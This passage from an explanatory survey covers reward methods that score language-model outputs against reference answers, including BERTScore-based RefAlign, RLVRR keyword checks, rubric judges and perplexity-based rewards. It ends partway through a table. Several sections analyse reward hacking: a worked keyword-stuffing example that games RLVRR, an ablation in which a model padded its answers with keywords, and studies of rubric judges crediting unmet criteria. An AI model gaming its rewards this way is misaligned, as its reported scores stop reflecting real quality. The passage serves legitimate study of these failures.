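Zhang and colleagues found errors of this kind when they ranked 560 translations by similarity to their references. One translation said "English" instead of "the German language", and people ranked it 558th while BERTScore ranked it 131st. BERTScore made the opposite error with a translation that gave a man's height as 1.80 metres instead of 5ft 11in, which people ranked 124th and BERTScore ranked 551st. In *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021), two sentences that were identical except for the words "happiness" and "anger" scored 0.85. *This is not correct!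 Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reviews earlier tests in which BERTScore stayed high for negated sentences.

The choice between precision, recall and F1 also affects which flaws BERTScore detects. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) deliberately damaged good texts and checked whether the scores fell. BERTScore's precision and F1 failed to penalise truncated summaries. Its recall penalised them, but failed a test in which the output was a copy of the source text.

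### How RefAlign turns similarity into a reward

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced RefAlign in *Learning from Reference Answers* after measuring the similarity between preferred and rejected responses in about 112,000 preference pairs from Anthropic. The average rescaled BERTScore was only 0.054, barely higher than for two random sentences. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to favour responses similar to the preferred ones, so Zhao and colleagues proposed rewarding that similarity directly. The argument has a gap, because the preferred response may be just as unlike other good responses.

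They therefore tested the idea on 600 prompts. BERTScore and a 7-billion-parameter reward model each picked the best of four responses, and GPT-4o compared the picks. BERTScore's pick won 24% of the time and lost 27% with responses from Zephyr-7B, and won 20% and lost 26% with responses from Mistral-7B. The rest were ties, including prompts where both scorers picked the same response. The test was fairly easy, because one of the four options was always a response people had rejected or just the word "none".

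This was also the only place where Zhao and colleagues varied the embedding network. Networks with 1.2 billion parameters did no better than the 750-million-parameter default. BART, a smaller network, did clearly worse than the default on Zephyr's responses (17% to 36%) but about as well on Mistral's (22.0% to 21.5%).

The reward in RefAlign is BERTScore recall with a small adjustment for length:

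$$r(y)=\left(1+\frac{1}{C+|y|}\right)R(y,t)$$

The constant C is 40 in the general-preference experiments. The first factor is meant to discourage long responses, but it is very weak, falling only from 1.007 at 100 tokens to 1.002 at 400. A longer response has more chances to match the reference's words, which can easily outweigh that half-percent drop.

The update follows REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. It works much like GRPO, with K responses per prompt (usually two), but each response's advantage is its reward minus the average. Rewards of 0.62 and 0.58 give advantages of 0.02 and −0.02, whereas GRPO would give 1 and −1. RefAlign is therefore less likely to magnify trivial differences.

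RefAlign uses no reward model, although it still has to run the embedding network. RefAlign also has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Elmakies and colleagues' BLEU training diverged without such a penalty, but RefAlign limits the size of each advantage and made only one or two passes through the data.

### General preferences

For general preferences, Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, an open preference dataset. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write three answers to each prompt and used a judging prompt to select the best as the reference. The training data therefore already included AI preference judgments.

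The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, both raw and statistically corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, and scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not need the starting model.

| Training | Mistral: corrected | Mistral: raw | Mistral: Arena-Hard | Llama: corrected | Llama: raw | Llama: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
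| SFT on the reference answers | 21.0 | 20.9 | 15.8 | 32.5 | 33.8 | 23.4 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 |
| RefAlign | 31.5 | 34.9 | 18.3 | 38.9 | 47.0 | 29.9 |
| SimPO on pairs ranked by similarity | 35.9 | 40.7 | 24.1 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 32.9 |

RefAlign beat DPO on Mistral. On Llama, it led DPO by nine points in raw win rate but trailed slightly after the length correction. Llama's answers averaged 2,433 characters after RefAlign training, compared with 1,921 after DPO and 1,977 before training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that recall probably contributes to this growth, and that their length factor and the shortening of very long references made only a marginal difference.

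The DPO and SimPO rows do not isolate the effect of RefAlign's scorer, because RefAlign also had help from a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Zhao and colleagues copied those rows from the SimPO paper, whose training pairs came from a reward model and did not include Llama-3.3-70B's answers. SFT is the better control because it used the same reference answers as RefAlign. RefAlign beat SFT on both benchmarks in the table, although SFT did better with Mistral on a third, MT-Bench (6.9 against 6.6 out of 10).

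### Safety

In the safety experiments each prompt has a helpful reference and a harmless one, which are usually the same text. RefAlign computes an advantage against each and adds them, giving harmlessness four times the weight:

$$A = A_{\text{help}} + 4A_{\text{harm}}$$

When the two references are identical, it drops the second term.

Zhao and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and compared it with Beaver-v3.0. Beaver's developers had trained it in three rounds of RLHF, using one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. GPT-4o compared Alpaca's and Beaver's answers to 83 inappropriate questions, such as how to reveal someone's personal information online.

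The results depended heavily on the references. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote them and chose which of its answers were more helpful and more harmless, RefAlign won 48% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 29%, and won 49% of the helpfulness comparisons and lost 35%. With answers from the original safety dataset as references, it won only 14% on harmlessness and lost 75%, worse than Alpaca before training (17% and 64%). Some of those references were poor. In one pair, the answer labelled safer gave the speed of sound as a range of temperatures.

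RefAlign's favourable harmlessness result was 40 wins and 24 losses, which may be partly luck. It lost narrowly, 43% to 45%, with four sampled responses per prompt instead of two. Models from the Beaver project scored responses to about 3,000 other prompts and rated RefAlign slightly more helpful than Beaver but slightly less safe.

The choice of metric affected the length of the answers as well as their quality. Alpaca's answers averaged 356 characters before training and 884 after training with BERTScore. The average was 900 with METEOR, which also favours recall, and 411 with EmbedLlama, an embedding metric that does not depend on length. However, the model trained with EmbedLlama won only 20% of the harmlessness comparisons.

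The trained model also picked up the refusal style of Llama-3.3-70B, which wrote the references and often began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot". When asked how to complain to management about an insult, the RefAlign model first declined to give specific advice and then offered general tips. Zhao and colleagues did not test human-written references, so it is unknown whether those would avoid such habits.

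### Confidence

A model should be right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. To encourage this, RefAlign compares each response's reward r and stated confidence c with those of the other responses to the prompt:

$$A_{\text{total}} = A + 0.5\cdot\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i}(c-c_i)(r-r_i)$$

Suppose two responses have rewards of 0.7 and 0.5 and stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.4. Their ordinary advantages are 0.10 and −0.10. Because the more confident response is also the better one, both advantages rise by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, to 0.15 and −0.05. The worse response is penalized less because its stated confidence was low.

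The reference answers were the preferred responses from an existing preference dataset, so this experiment still relied on preference labels. The main baseline, CONQORD, used the same dataset to train a reward model. Zhao and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama-2-7B's error was 0.633 with simple prompting, 0.186 with CONQORD and 0.018 with RefAlign. Its accuracy was 24% with both prompting and CONQORD, and 35% with RefAlign. Llama-2-13B improved similarly, but Mistral-7B's calibration error was lower with CONQORD (0.023) than with RefAlign (0.145).

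A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that was right 35% of the time and always stated 35% confidence would have an error of zero. Zhao and colleagues report only calibration error and accuracy, which are not enough to rule this out.

### Weaker results from other groups

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used BERTScore as a GRPO reward for two small instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. GPT-4's average rating fell from 3.59 to 3.49 out of 5 for the 3B model and from 3.21 to 2.47 for the 1.5B model. Human ratings of the 3B model barely changed (3.21 to 3.23).

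Weak references are a likely reason. They came from Reddit answers, web documents and an older OpenAI model, and SFT on them lowered the 3B model's rating to 2.59. This suggests that many were worse than what the model could already write, so imitating them didn't improve its responses. With the same references, a small scorer trained on human ratings raised the 3B model's rating to 3.98 when GPT-4 was the judge and 3.36 when people were.

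The evidence is also mixed on whether embeddings make a better reward than word counting. Chang and colleagues found no gain over BLEU in their five-reference runs, but *Shaping Explanations* (2025) found that embeddings did better when training a model to explain its answers. Three AI judges rated its embedding-based version 47 Elo points above the ROUGE version, which corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Some developers use BERTScore as only one part of a reward, as in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026).

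### A negative result in activation verbalisation

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tried BERTScore on an unusual task in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. A language model represents the text it reads as internal vectors called activations, and the team trained a second model to reconstruct the text from just one of them. The original text, at most 64 tokens long, is the reference.

After SFT on the originals, the model wrote eight reconstructions of each text. A scorer picked a good one and a bad one, and the model trained on these pairs in a single round of DPO. One scorer was BERTScore F1. The others had a language model, Qwen3-32B, read only the reconstruction, answer a question about the text's gist or about a detail, and then grade that answer against the original. The model trained on about 18,000 pairs for each scorer.

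| Pairs ranked by | BERTScore F1 | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Judge, gist question | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Judge, detail question | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Ranking by BERTScore had almost no effect. The falls in gist and detail are small enough to be noise, because the gist gain in the team's main setting varied by about 0.01 between repeated runs. BERTScore did not rise either, so reward hacking does not explain the falls.

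The judge's advantage is probably somewhat overstated, because Qwen3-32B both ranked the training pairs and graded the final results. Training on the gist question also reduced the overlap in exact names and numbers from 0.232 to 0.201.

Several differences could explain why BERTScore helped in RefAlign but not here. SFT had already trained the reconstruction model to reproduce the reference word for word, and many of its remaining errors may have been wrong names and details, which BERTScore detects poorly. RefAlign's models had more to gain from their references, since a chat answer can move closer to a stronger model's answer by covering more points or adopting its layout. RefAlign also kept sampling new responses during training, whereas the reconstruction model learned from a fixed set of pairs. Using pairs was probably not the problem itself, because SimPO did well on pairs ranked by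 similarity.

F1 also penalises extra words in a response that match nothing in the reference, while RefAlign's recall does not. The judge's questions were closer to recall, since a false detail counted against a response only if it affected the answer. No experiment has separated these explanations, but Shi and colleagues compared BERTScore with a judge as a source of DPO pairs for general-purpose assistants. The section on RefEval covers that comparison.

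## Checking for key points taken from the reference: RLVRR

BERTScore gives most words in a reference answer similar weight, so one wrong name barely lowers the score. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards) to decide in advance which words matter. Before training, a language model picks out keywords from each reference answer and writes small programs that check length and layout, so scoring during training doesn't need a model.

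### Turning a reference answer into checks

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, does all the preparation. It first reads the question, without the reference answer, and lists the key points that a response must address. For the question about red leaves, one point might be which pigment produces the colour. It then reads the reference and picks keywords for each point, such as "anthocyanins". Each keyword is one or two words long, and the keywords together make up about 15% of the reference.

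For style, GPT-4o-mini reads only the reference and writes three to six short Python functions. One might return "true" if the response's word count is within a certain range, and another if the response uses bullet points. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

GPT-4o-mini derives the key points from the question, so the reference cannot add any. If a reference includes a useful warning that fits none of the listed points, RLVRR gives a response no credit for repeating it.

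### How the rules score a response

For each key point, a program searches the response for the keywords and lists the matches in the order they appear, including repeats. It does the same for the reference. The score for that point is the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS) of keywords, the same shared-order match that ROUGE-L uses, divided by the length of the longer list. The content reward is the average over all M key points:

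$$r_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{LCS}(K_t^m,K_y^m)}{\max(|K_t^m|,|K_y^m|)}$$

Here $K_t^m$ and $K_y^m$ are the keyword lists for point m in the reference and the response. If the reference has A, B, C, D and the response has A, C, B, the longest common subsequence is either A, B or A, C. The score is therefore 2/4, although three of the four keywords are present.

Suppose the response matches a second key point perfectly, which makes its content reward 0.75, and passes style checks with a total weight of 0.7. RLVRR averages the content and style rewards, so the result is 0.725.

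This rule handles the earlier treaty example better than BLEU does. If the keywords in "the treaty was signed in Paris in 1951" are "Paris" and "1951", the false sentence about Rome scores 0.5 for content and the paraphrase "Paris hosted the signing of the treaty in 1951" scores 1. But "In 1951 the treaty was signed in Paris" also scores 0.5, because it reverses the order of the keywords. Synonyms don't count as matches, so a response that says "the French capital" gets no credit for "Paris".

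RLVRR uses three references per prompt, all written by GPT-4o-mini, to allow for different phrasings. All three share the same key points, and the score for each point is the highest it gets against any of them. A response can therefore follow one reference on the first point and another on the second.

Jiang and colleagues also run each reference through its own checks and drop the item if the content and style rewards both fall below 0.7. This is a weak filter. By the formula, a reference scores 1 on any point whose keywords it contains, so its content reward can be low only if GPT-4o-mini listed keywords that are not in the text. An item with faulty style programs also stays in if its content reward is at least 0.7. The filter can't detect a mistake in the reference, so a reference that named Rome would pass.

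### Results against SFT, reward models and BLEU

Jiang and colleagues trained with GRPO on 10,000 open-ended prompts with answers by GPT-4o-mini, sampling eight responses per prompt. The table gives averages over five benchmarks and three runs. The reward model is the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, and the RLPR method rewards a model for making the reference answer more probable.

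| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| SFT, same 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| SFT, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| GRPO with GPT-4o-mini judging a checklist | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
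| GRPO with RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| GRPO with RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

RLVRR scored highest on all three models, even compared with SFT on ten times as many prompts. It also scored highest when training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 46.4 compared with 44.5 for the reward model and 44.0 for DPO on pairs that GPT-4o-mini chose.

Most of RLVRR's lead over the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B came from two benchmarks that test whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. It led by 4.6 points on IFEval and 5.6 on FollowBench, but by only 0.8 on AlpacaEval and 1.4 on Arena-Hard, which are closer to a general test of preference. The fifth benchmark, MT-Bench, hardly affects the average because its scores run from 1 to 10 while the others are percentages.

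OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judged every benchmark except IFEval, which scores responses with programs, and it might favour responses that resemble those of another OpenAI model. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the references and the checks instead, the 3B model's average fell from 31.1 to 28.9, about level with the reward model. SFT fell by a similar amount, from 26.7 to 24.8. Weaker references or the judge's bias could explain the drops, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

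Some evidence suggests that scoring causes less forgetting than SFT. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74.2 to 70.9 after SFT on 100,000 prompts but rose to 75.7 with RLVRR. SFT on the smaller set didn't lower the score (75.2), so the amount of training may matter more than the method.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues used SFT to train a fresh copy of the base model on the RLVRR-trained 3B model's responses. This copy scored 29.2, compared with 26.7 after SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers to the same number of prompts. The RLVRR-trained model's responses were probably easier to learn from because they were closer to what the base model would write.

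RLVRR also adds little expense or training time. Using GPT-4o-mini cost an estimated $21.36, including $8.33 for the two extra references per prompt. Each training step took 0.7% longer than with random rewards, compared with 8.3% longer for the reward model. Since generating responses takes most of the time, avoiding the reward model shortens each step by only about 7%.

### Which parts of the reward matter

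Jiang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and retrained Qwen2.5-3B each time:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full RLVRR | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| Keywords picked without key points | 30.2 |
| Equal weights for the style checks | 29.9 |
| No style reward | 28.3 |
| Keywords picked by a word-frequency formula | 27.4 |
| Keywords picked at random | 27.0 |
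| No content reward | 18.1 |
| Share of keywords present, ignoring order and repeats | 17.8 |

Most of RLVRR's gain comes from the content reward, but the choice of keywords matters less than one might expect. RLVRR still scored 27.0, ahead of BLEU and about level with SFT, when its keywords were a random 15% of the reference's words, excluding common ones such as "the". Part of its advantage over BLEU must therefore come from something simpler than using a model to pick important words, such as ignoring common words or checking layout separately.

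Removing the style reward lowered the scores on IFEval and FollowBench by only about one point each, even though many of their instructions concern format, but it lowered Arena-Hard from 35.3 to 28.5. This may be because instructions in a prompt become key points, so the content reward already covers them, while the style checks train the model to use a layout that the Arena-Hard judge scores higher.

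Rewarding the same keywords in every response could also make a model repetitive. To test this, Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and measured their overlap with Self-BLEU, which compares each response with the others, so lower scores mean more variety. RLVRR scored 24.0, the reward model 23.9 and the official instruction-trained model 23.7. The wording was about equally varied, but Self-BLEU doesn't measure variety in ideas. The five responses could still make the same points in different words, which the content reward encourages.

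### Why BLEU lost to SFT here

On Qwen2.5-7B, BLEU scored 4.7 points below SFT in Jiang and colleagues' experiments but 4.6 points above it in Chang and colleagues' main comparison. Much of this disagreement comes from how long each team ran SFT. Chang and colleagues made one pass through the data in that comparison, while Jiang and colleagues made three, with a learning rate four times as high. When Chang and colleagues ran SFT for longer, it also beat BLEU, by 1.2 points on the 7B model and 3.9 on the 3B model. Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap of 2.9 points on the 3B model.

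The larger gap on the 7B model may come from the choice of prompts. Jiang and colleagues sampled prompts at random instead of choosing those with the lowest initial BLEU, which probably hurt the BLEU reward more than the others.

The references also differ. Jiang and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini's answers, which may be easier to imitate than Chang and colleagues' mixture. Both teams ran the original Arena-Hard with the same judge, but the scores are only roughly comparable because the untrained model scored 16.2 in one paper and 8.9 in the other. Chang and colleagues' 7B model reached 31.4 with the longer SFT and 29.3 with BLEU, while Jiang and colleagues' reached 53.2 with SFT and 44.1 with BLEU. BLEU did much better with GPT-4o-mini's answers, but SFT gained even more.

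### Rubrics and feedback written from reference answers

A judge model can recognise paraphrases that string matching misses. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn each reference answer into a rubric of about seven criteria, each labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o-mini then used the rubric to judge each response, either criterion by criterion or with a single rating from 1 to 10, and the single rating worked better.

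They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which has its own rubrics by physicians:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge alone | 23.9 |
| Judge with the reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge with a rubric written without the reference | 32.0 |
| Judge with a rubric written from the reference | 35.9 |
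| Judge with a rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Writing the rubric from the reference raised the score by 3.9 points compared with writing it without a reference, and by 4.2 points compared with showing the judge the reference directly. The test favours rubrics somewhat because HealthBench also scores responses by rubric.

A rubric can also contain much that is not in the reference. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' examples, the entire reference answer is "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene", but the rubric has seven criteria. One requires the response to explain the effect of "immulcifiers", a word that appears in the question and is presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". Most of the criteria came from the question and the model's own knowledge. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) does without a given reference and has a model synthesise an answer, then write yes-or-no criteria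 from it.

*Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (Mehri, Chen et al., 2026) uses reference answers to write new training data instead of scoring responses. GPT-4o-mini described what made each of 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers good. It then used those descriptions to write similar prompts and improve its answers to them. SFT on 10,000 of these new prompts and answers raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 22.9% to 44.0%. Feedback on each new answer, without a reference, gave 42.9%, a difference within the margin of error. The difference was larger on Arena-Hard, at 35.9% against 30.8%. With this method, one reference can guide the answers to many prompts, but the method never ranks the model's own responses, so it can't teach the model which of them to avoid.

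### What would a response stuffed with keywords score?

Jiang and colleagues argue that scoring by rule greatly reduces reward hacking. A reward model may give higher scores for flattery or a confident tone, while a rule does not. But a rule also can't measure whether a response makes sense.

Suppose someone deletes everything from a reference answer except its keywords. The remaining list is unreadable, but it scores a perfect 1 for content because it has every keyword in the right order. At about 15% of the reference's length, it would probably fail most style checks, for a total of around 0.5. Adding enough filler, headings and bullet points to pass those checks would bring the total close to 1.

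The model being trained doesn't see the reference, so it would have to guess the keywords. Repeating keywords lowers the score. If the reference has A, B, C, D and the response goes through all four twice, the score is 4/8. But wrong guesses have no effect, because the response's list includes only words that match a keyword. For the treaty question, "Paris, Rome, London, 1950, 1951" matches "Paris" and "1951" in the right order and scores 1. Only the style checks discourage such hedging, and they do so weakly. A length check with a weight of 0.2 contributes 0.1 to the total reward, so failing it still increases the total if the extra words raise the content reward by more than 0.2.

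The last row of the ablation table shows that a model will exploit a rule of this kind. When rewarded for the share of keywords present, it wrote extremely long responses to include more keywords and performed slightly worse than with no content reward. Dividing by the length of the longer list and requiring the right order prevented this. Under the full reward, responses grew longer at first, then shortened and levelled off, while responses from the model trained with the reward model kept growing. This is good evidence that the full reward does not encourage padding, but the run made only one pass through 10,000 prompts and had no human ratings, which might have revealed other problems.

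False statements are harder to rule out. The paper prints several models' answers to the question "Did Facebook corporation change its name?" Suppose the keywords are "Meta" and "October 2021", in that order. The model trained with the reward model wrongly answered no and the RLVRR model correctly answered yes, but both mentioned "Meta", then "October 2021", then "Meta" again, so both score 2/3. The SFT model's short, correct answer gives the year without the month and scores 1/2.

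Replacing the rules with a judge does not remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific rubrics and checked the judge's verdicts against three frontier models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all three models rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria, and 65% by the end of training. Often the response met only half of a two-part criterion, or mentioned the topic without making the required claim. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept the figure between 15% and 21%.

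Even with the stronger judge, the responses got worse in ways that the rubrics did not cover. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which summarises these experiments, rubric scoring favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete but less concise and less factually accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something. RLVRR's content reward has much the same bias, since it gives credit for expected keywords and does not penalise false claims around them.

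Some newer methods are designed to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in rubrics before training. It also describes another method, Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice.

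## Using the probability of real text: next chapters and reference answers

RLVRR gives a response credit for containing particular words. Another approach gives it credit for making a reference text easier to predict, even if the two share no wording. For example, if a model writes a good plan for the next chapter of a novel, a language model given that plan should assign a higher probability to the real chapter. Good reasoning about a question should likewise raise the probability of the right answer.

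### Log-probability and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given everything before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the text's log-probability. Longer texts almost always have lower totals, so researchers often use perplexity, which averages over the tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(t\mid x,z)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|t|}\sum_{j=1}^{|t|}\log\pi(t_j\mid x,z,t_{<j})\right)$$

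Here x is the prompt, z is the plan or reasoning, and t is the reference text, which has |t| tokens. A perplexity of 12 means that predicting each token is, on average, as hard as guessing among 12 equally likely options.

Suppose a 100-token passage has a perplexity of 12 without a plan and 10 with one. With the plan, the typical probability of a token rises from 1/12 to 1/10, and the log-probability of the passage rises from −248.5 to −230.3. The plan lowers the perplexity by (12 − 10)/12, or 16.7%, and makes the whole passage about 80 million times more probable.

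### Predicting the next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, used this measure to train a model to plan fiction. They bought 30 novels published in or after 2024 and used 22 for training (1,004 chapters), four for validation and four for testing. For each chapter, the model received a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the chapter to be planned. It then reasoned about these and wrote a more detailed plan.

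A frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, measured the perplexity of the real chapter with and without the plan. The reward depended on how much the plan lowered perplexity: 0 for less than 0.05%, 0.5 for up to 1%, 0.9 for up to 2%, and 1 for anything more. The drop from 12 to 10 is about 17%, far more than a reward of 1 requires. Before training, the plans raised perplexity by 0.06% on average, so the reward of 0.5 for small gains gave the model something to learn from. Training used GRPO with 16 plans per chapter.

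The method required no labelling, and novelists wrote all the text that determines the reward. AI played a smaller role, with Llama-3.3-70B writing the plot sketches, summaries and character notes in the prompts. The scorer saw these both with and without the plan, so they did not directly favour one plan over another. Because of copyright, Gurung and Lapata could not release their dataset or trained models.

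To test the plans, the frozen model wrote new chapters from them. People who worked in creative writing compared these with chapters from three baselines, using five chapters from each of the four test novels. One person judged each pair.

| Chapters from trained plans compared with | Preferred | Not preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the real chapters | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| No plan | 13 | 4 | 3 |
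| Plans from the untrained model | 11 | 6 | 3 |

The comparison with untrained plans is the best test of the reward, since both sides had a plan and only the training differed, but a split of 11 to 6 could easily be luck. The result against SFT is clearer, but the SFT model was a weak baseline. It had overfitted to the small set of chapters, repeated itself so much that Gurung and Lapata had to cut its output short, and lost 17 of 20 comparisons to the model with no plan.

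Trained plans mainly improved creativity and language, although better planning would be expected to improve plot and characters. Leaving out ties, annotators preferred chapters written with trained plans to those written without a plan in 81% of comparisons for creativity and 80% for language, but only 53% for plot and 47% for characters. The language result may mean little, because in a separate check annotators agreed on that question barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.06, compared with 0.21 for overall preference). With a 3-billion-parameter model, trained plans beat no plan by only 9 to 8. In early tests, people almost always preferred the published chapter to anything the models wrote.

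Results also varied by genre. Some of the test novels count towards two genres:

| Genre | Perplexity reduction, untrained plans | Perplexity reduction, trained plans | Trained plans against no plan (won–lost–tied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68% | 1.68% | 5–0–0 |
| Fantasy | 0.50% | 1.11% | 4–4–2 |
| Romance | 0.27% | 0.91% | 2–2–1 |
| Historical | −0.33% | 0.60% | 6–2–2 |

Training improved the perplexity score in every genre. But the five wins in science fiction all came from one novel, so they don't show that the method suits the genre. Annotators tended to prefer chapters whose plans lowered perplexity more (rank correlation 0.33 across 60 comparisons), which suggests a weak link between the reward and human preference.

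### Why a high-scoring plan may not be a good one

Probability measures what a reader of the plan would expect, which is not always what is good. If the novelist kills off a character, a plan that predicts the death scores well. A plan with an equally good twist that the novelist didn't use would probably score badly, because it leads the scorer to expect events that don't happen in the real text. The reward teaches the model to anticipate published authors' choices, which improves its writing only to the extent that those choices are better than its own.

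The highest-scoring plan would be a copy of the chapter, which would bring perplexity close to 1. A model that had memorised the novel could write long passages of it into the plan, so Gurung and Lapata chose recent books. They found little evidence that these books were in Qwen's training data.

Although the model could not copy the chapter, it learned to copy more of the prompt into its reasoning. About 39% of the three-word sequences in the 7B model's reasoning also appeared in the story information before training, compared with 70% afterward. Repeating relevant details just before the chapter may help the scorer use them, even if the plan adds few ideas.

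Two of the printed plans, both for a chapter of Grady Hendrix's *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, show how little the score depends on whether a plan makes sense. The plan from before training opens with many lines of garbled placeholders, followed by a readable summary. It lowered perplexity by 1.50%, enough for a reward of 0.9. The plan from after training lowered perplexity by 2.58% and would earn the full reward, although its summary continues past the chapter to the end of the novel and uses the phrase "with a sense of closure" four times.

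### Short reference answers: VeriFree and RLPR

The same idea works for questions with known answers. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called VeriFree. The model reasons about a question, and a program then puts the reference answer where the model's own answer would go. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after its reasoning.

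Suppose the reference answer is "8/5" and the model gives it a probability of 0.3 after its reasoning. A program that checked a sampled answer would return 1 about 30% of the time and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. The average is the same, but VeriFree removes the randomness of sampling an answer.

This equivalence holds only when a single string is correct. If the reference answer is "8/5", "1.6" is also right, but its probability doesn't count towards the reward. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a set of mathematics problems, results improved slightly. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) instead measures how probable the reference answer is after the model's own answer, so "1.6" could earn credit because it makes "8/5" more likely. *GeneralThinker* (2026) supplements the usual right-or-wrong reward with the log-probability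 of the correct answer. This can distinguish between two lines of reasoning that both ended in a wrong answer.

Training with VeriFree worked about as well as training with a learned checker. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, VeriFree raised the Qwen3-8B base model's score from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training the same model with a 1.5-billion-parameter checker, which judged whether answers matched the reference, raised it to 65.9%. The two methods were level when the model being trained had 1.7 billion parameters.

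VeriFree multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so one unlikely token can ruin the score. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, averaged them instead. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.0063 and their mean is 0.54. Raising the first probability to 0.05, perhaps because the reasoning used a closer synonym, makes the product five times as large but raises the mean only to 0.55. RLPR also subtracts the score that the answer gets without any reasoning:

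$$r=\text{clip}\left(\bar p(t\mid x,z)-\bar p(t\mid x),\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here p̄ is the mean token probability, and the clipping keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Reasoning therefore receives little reward when the answer is easy to guess.

Averaging made a large difference. On TheoremQA, a test of university-level science and mathematics, RLPR scored 55.4 with averaging and 33.5 when Yu and colleagues multiplied instead. Without the subtraction, it scored 52.7. Across seven benchmarks, RLPR raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 40.9 to 53.6, compared with 52.6 for rule-based checking and 49.4 for the team's own run of VeriFree.

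Jiang and colleagues object that VeriFree and RLPR were both tested on answers of only about ten words. VeriFree's training data excluded answers of seven or more tokens. RLPR had no such limit, but it was still tested on benchmarks that grade short final answers as right or wrong, so the results don't show whether the reward can train a model to write a good essay or a helpful reply. RLPR did worse than RLVRR on the open-ended prompts that Jiang and colleagues used.

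### Extending the method to long answers

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on short mathematics answers and on two sets of long answers, one of mathematical proofs and one of replies to general instructions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the proofs. Lower perplexity means that the model assigned higher probability to the reference proofs.

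| Training | Perplexity of reference proofs | Length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
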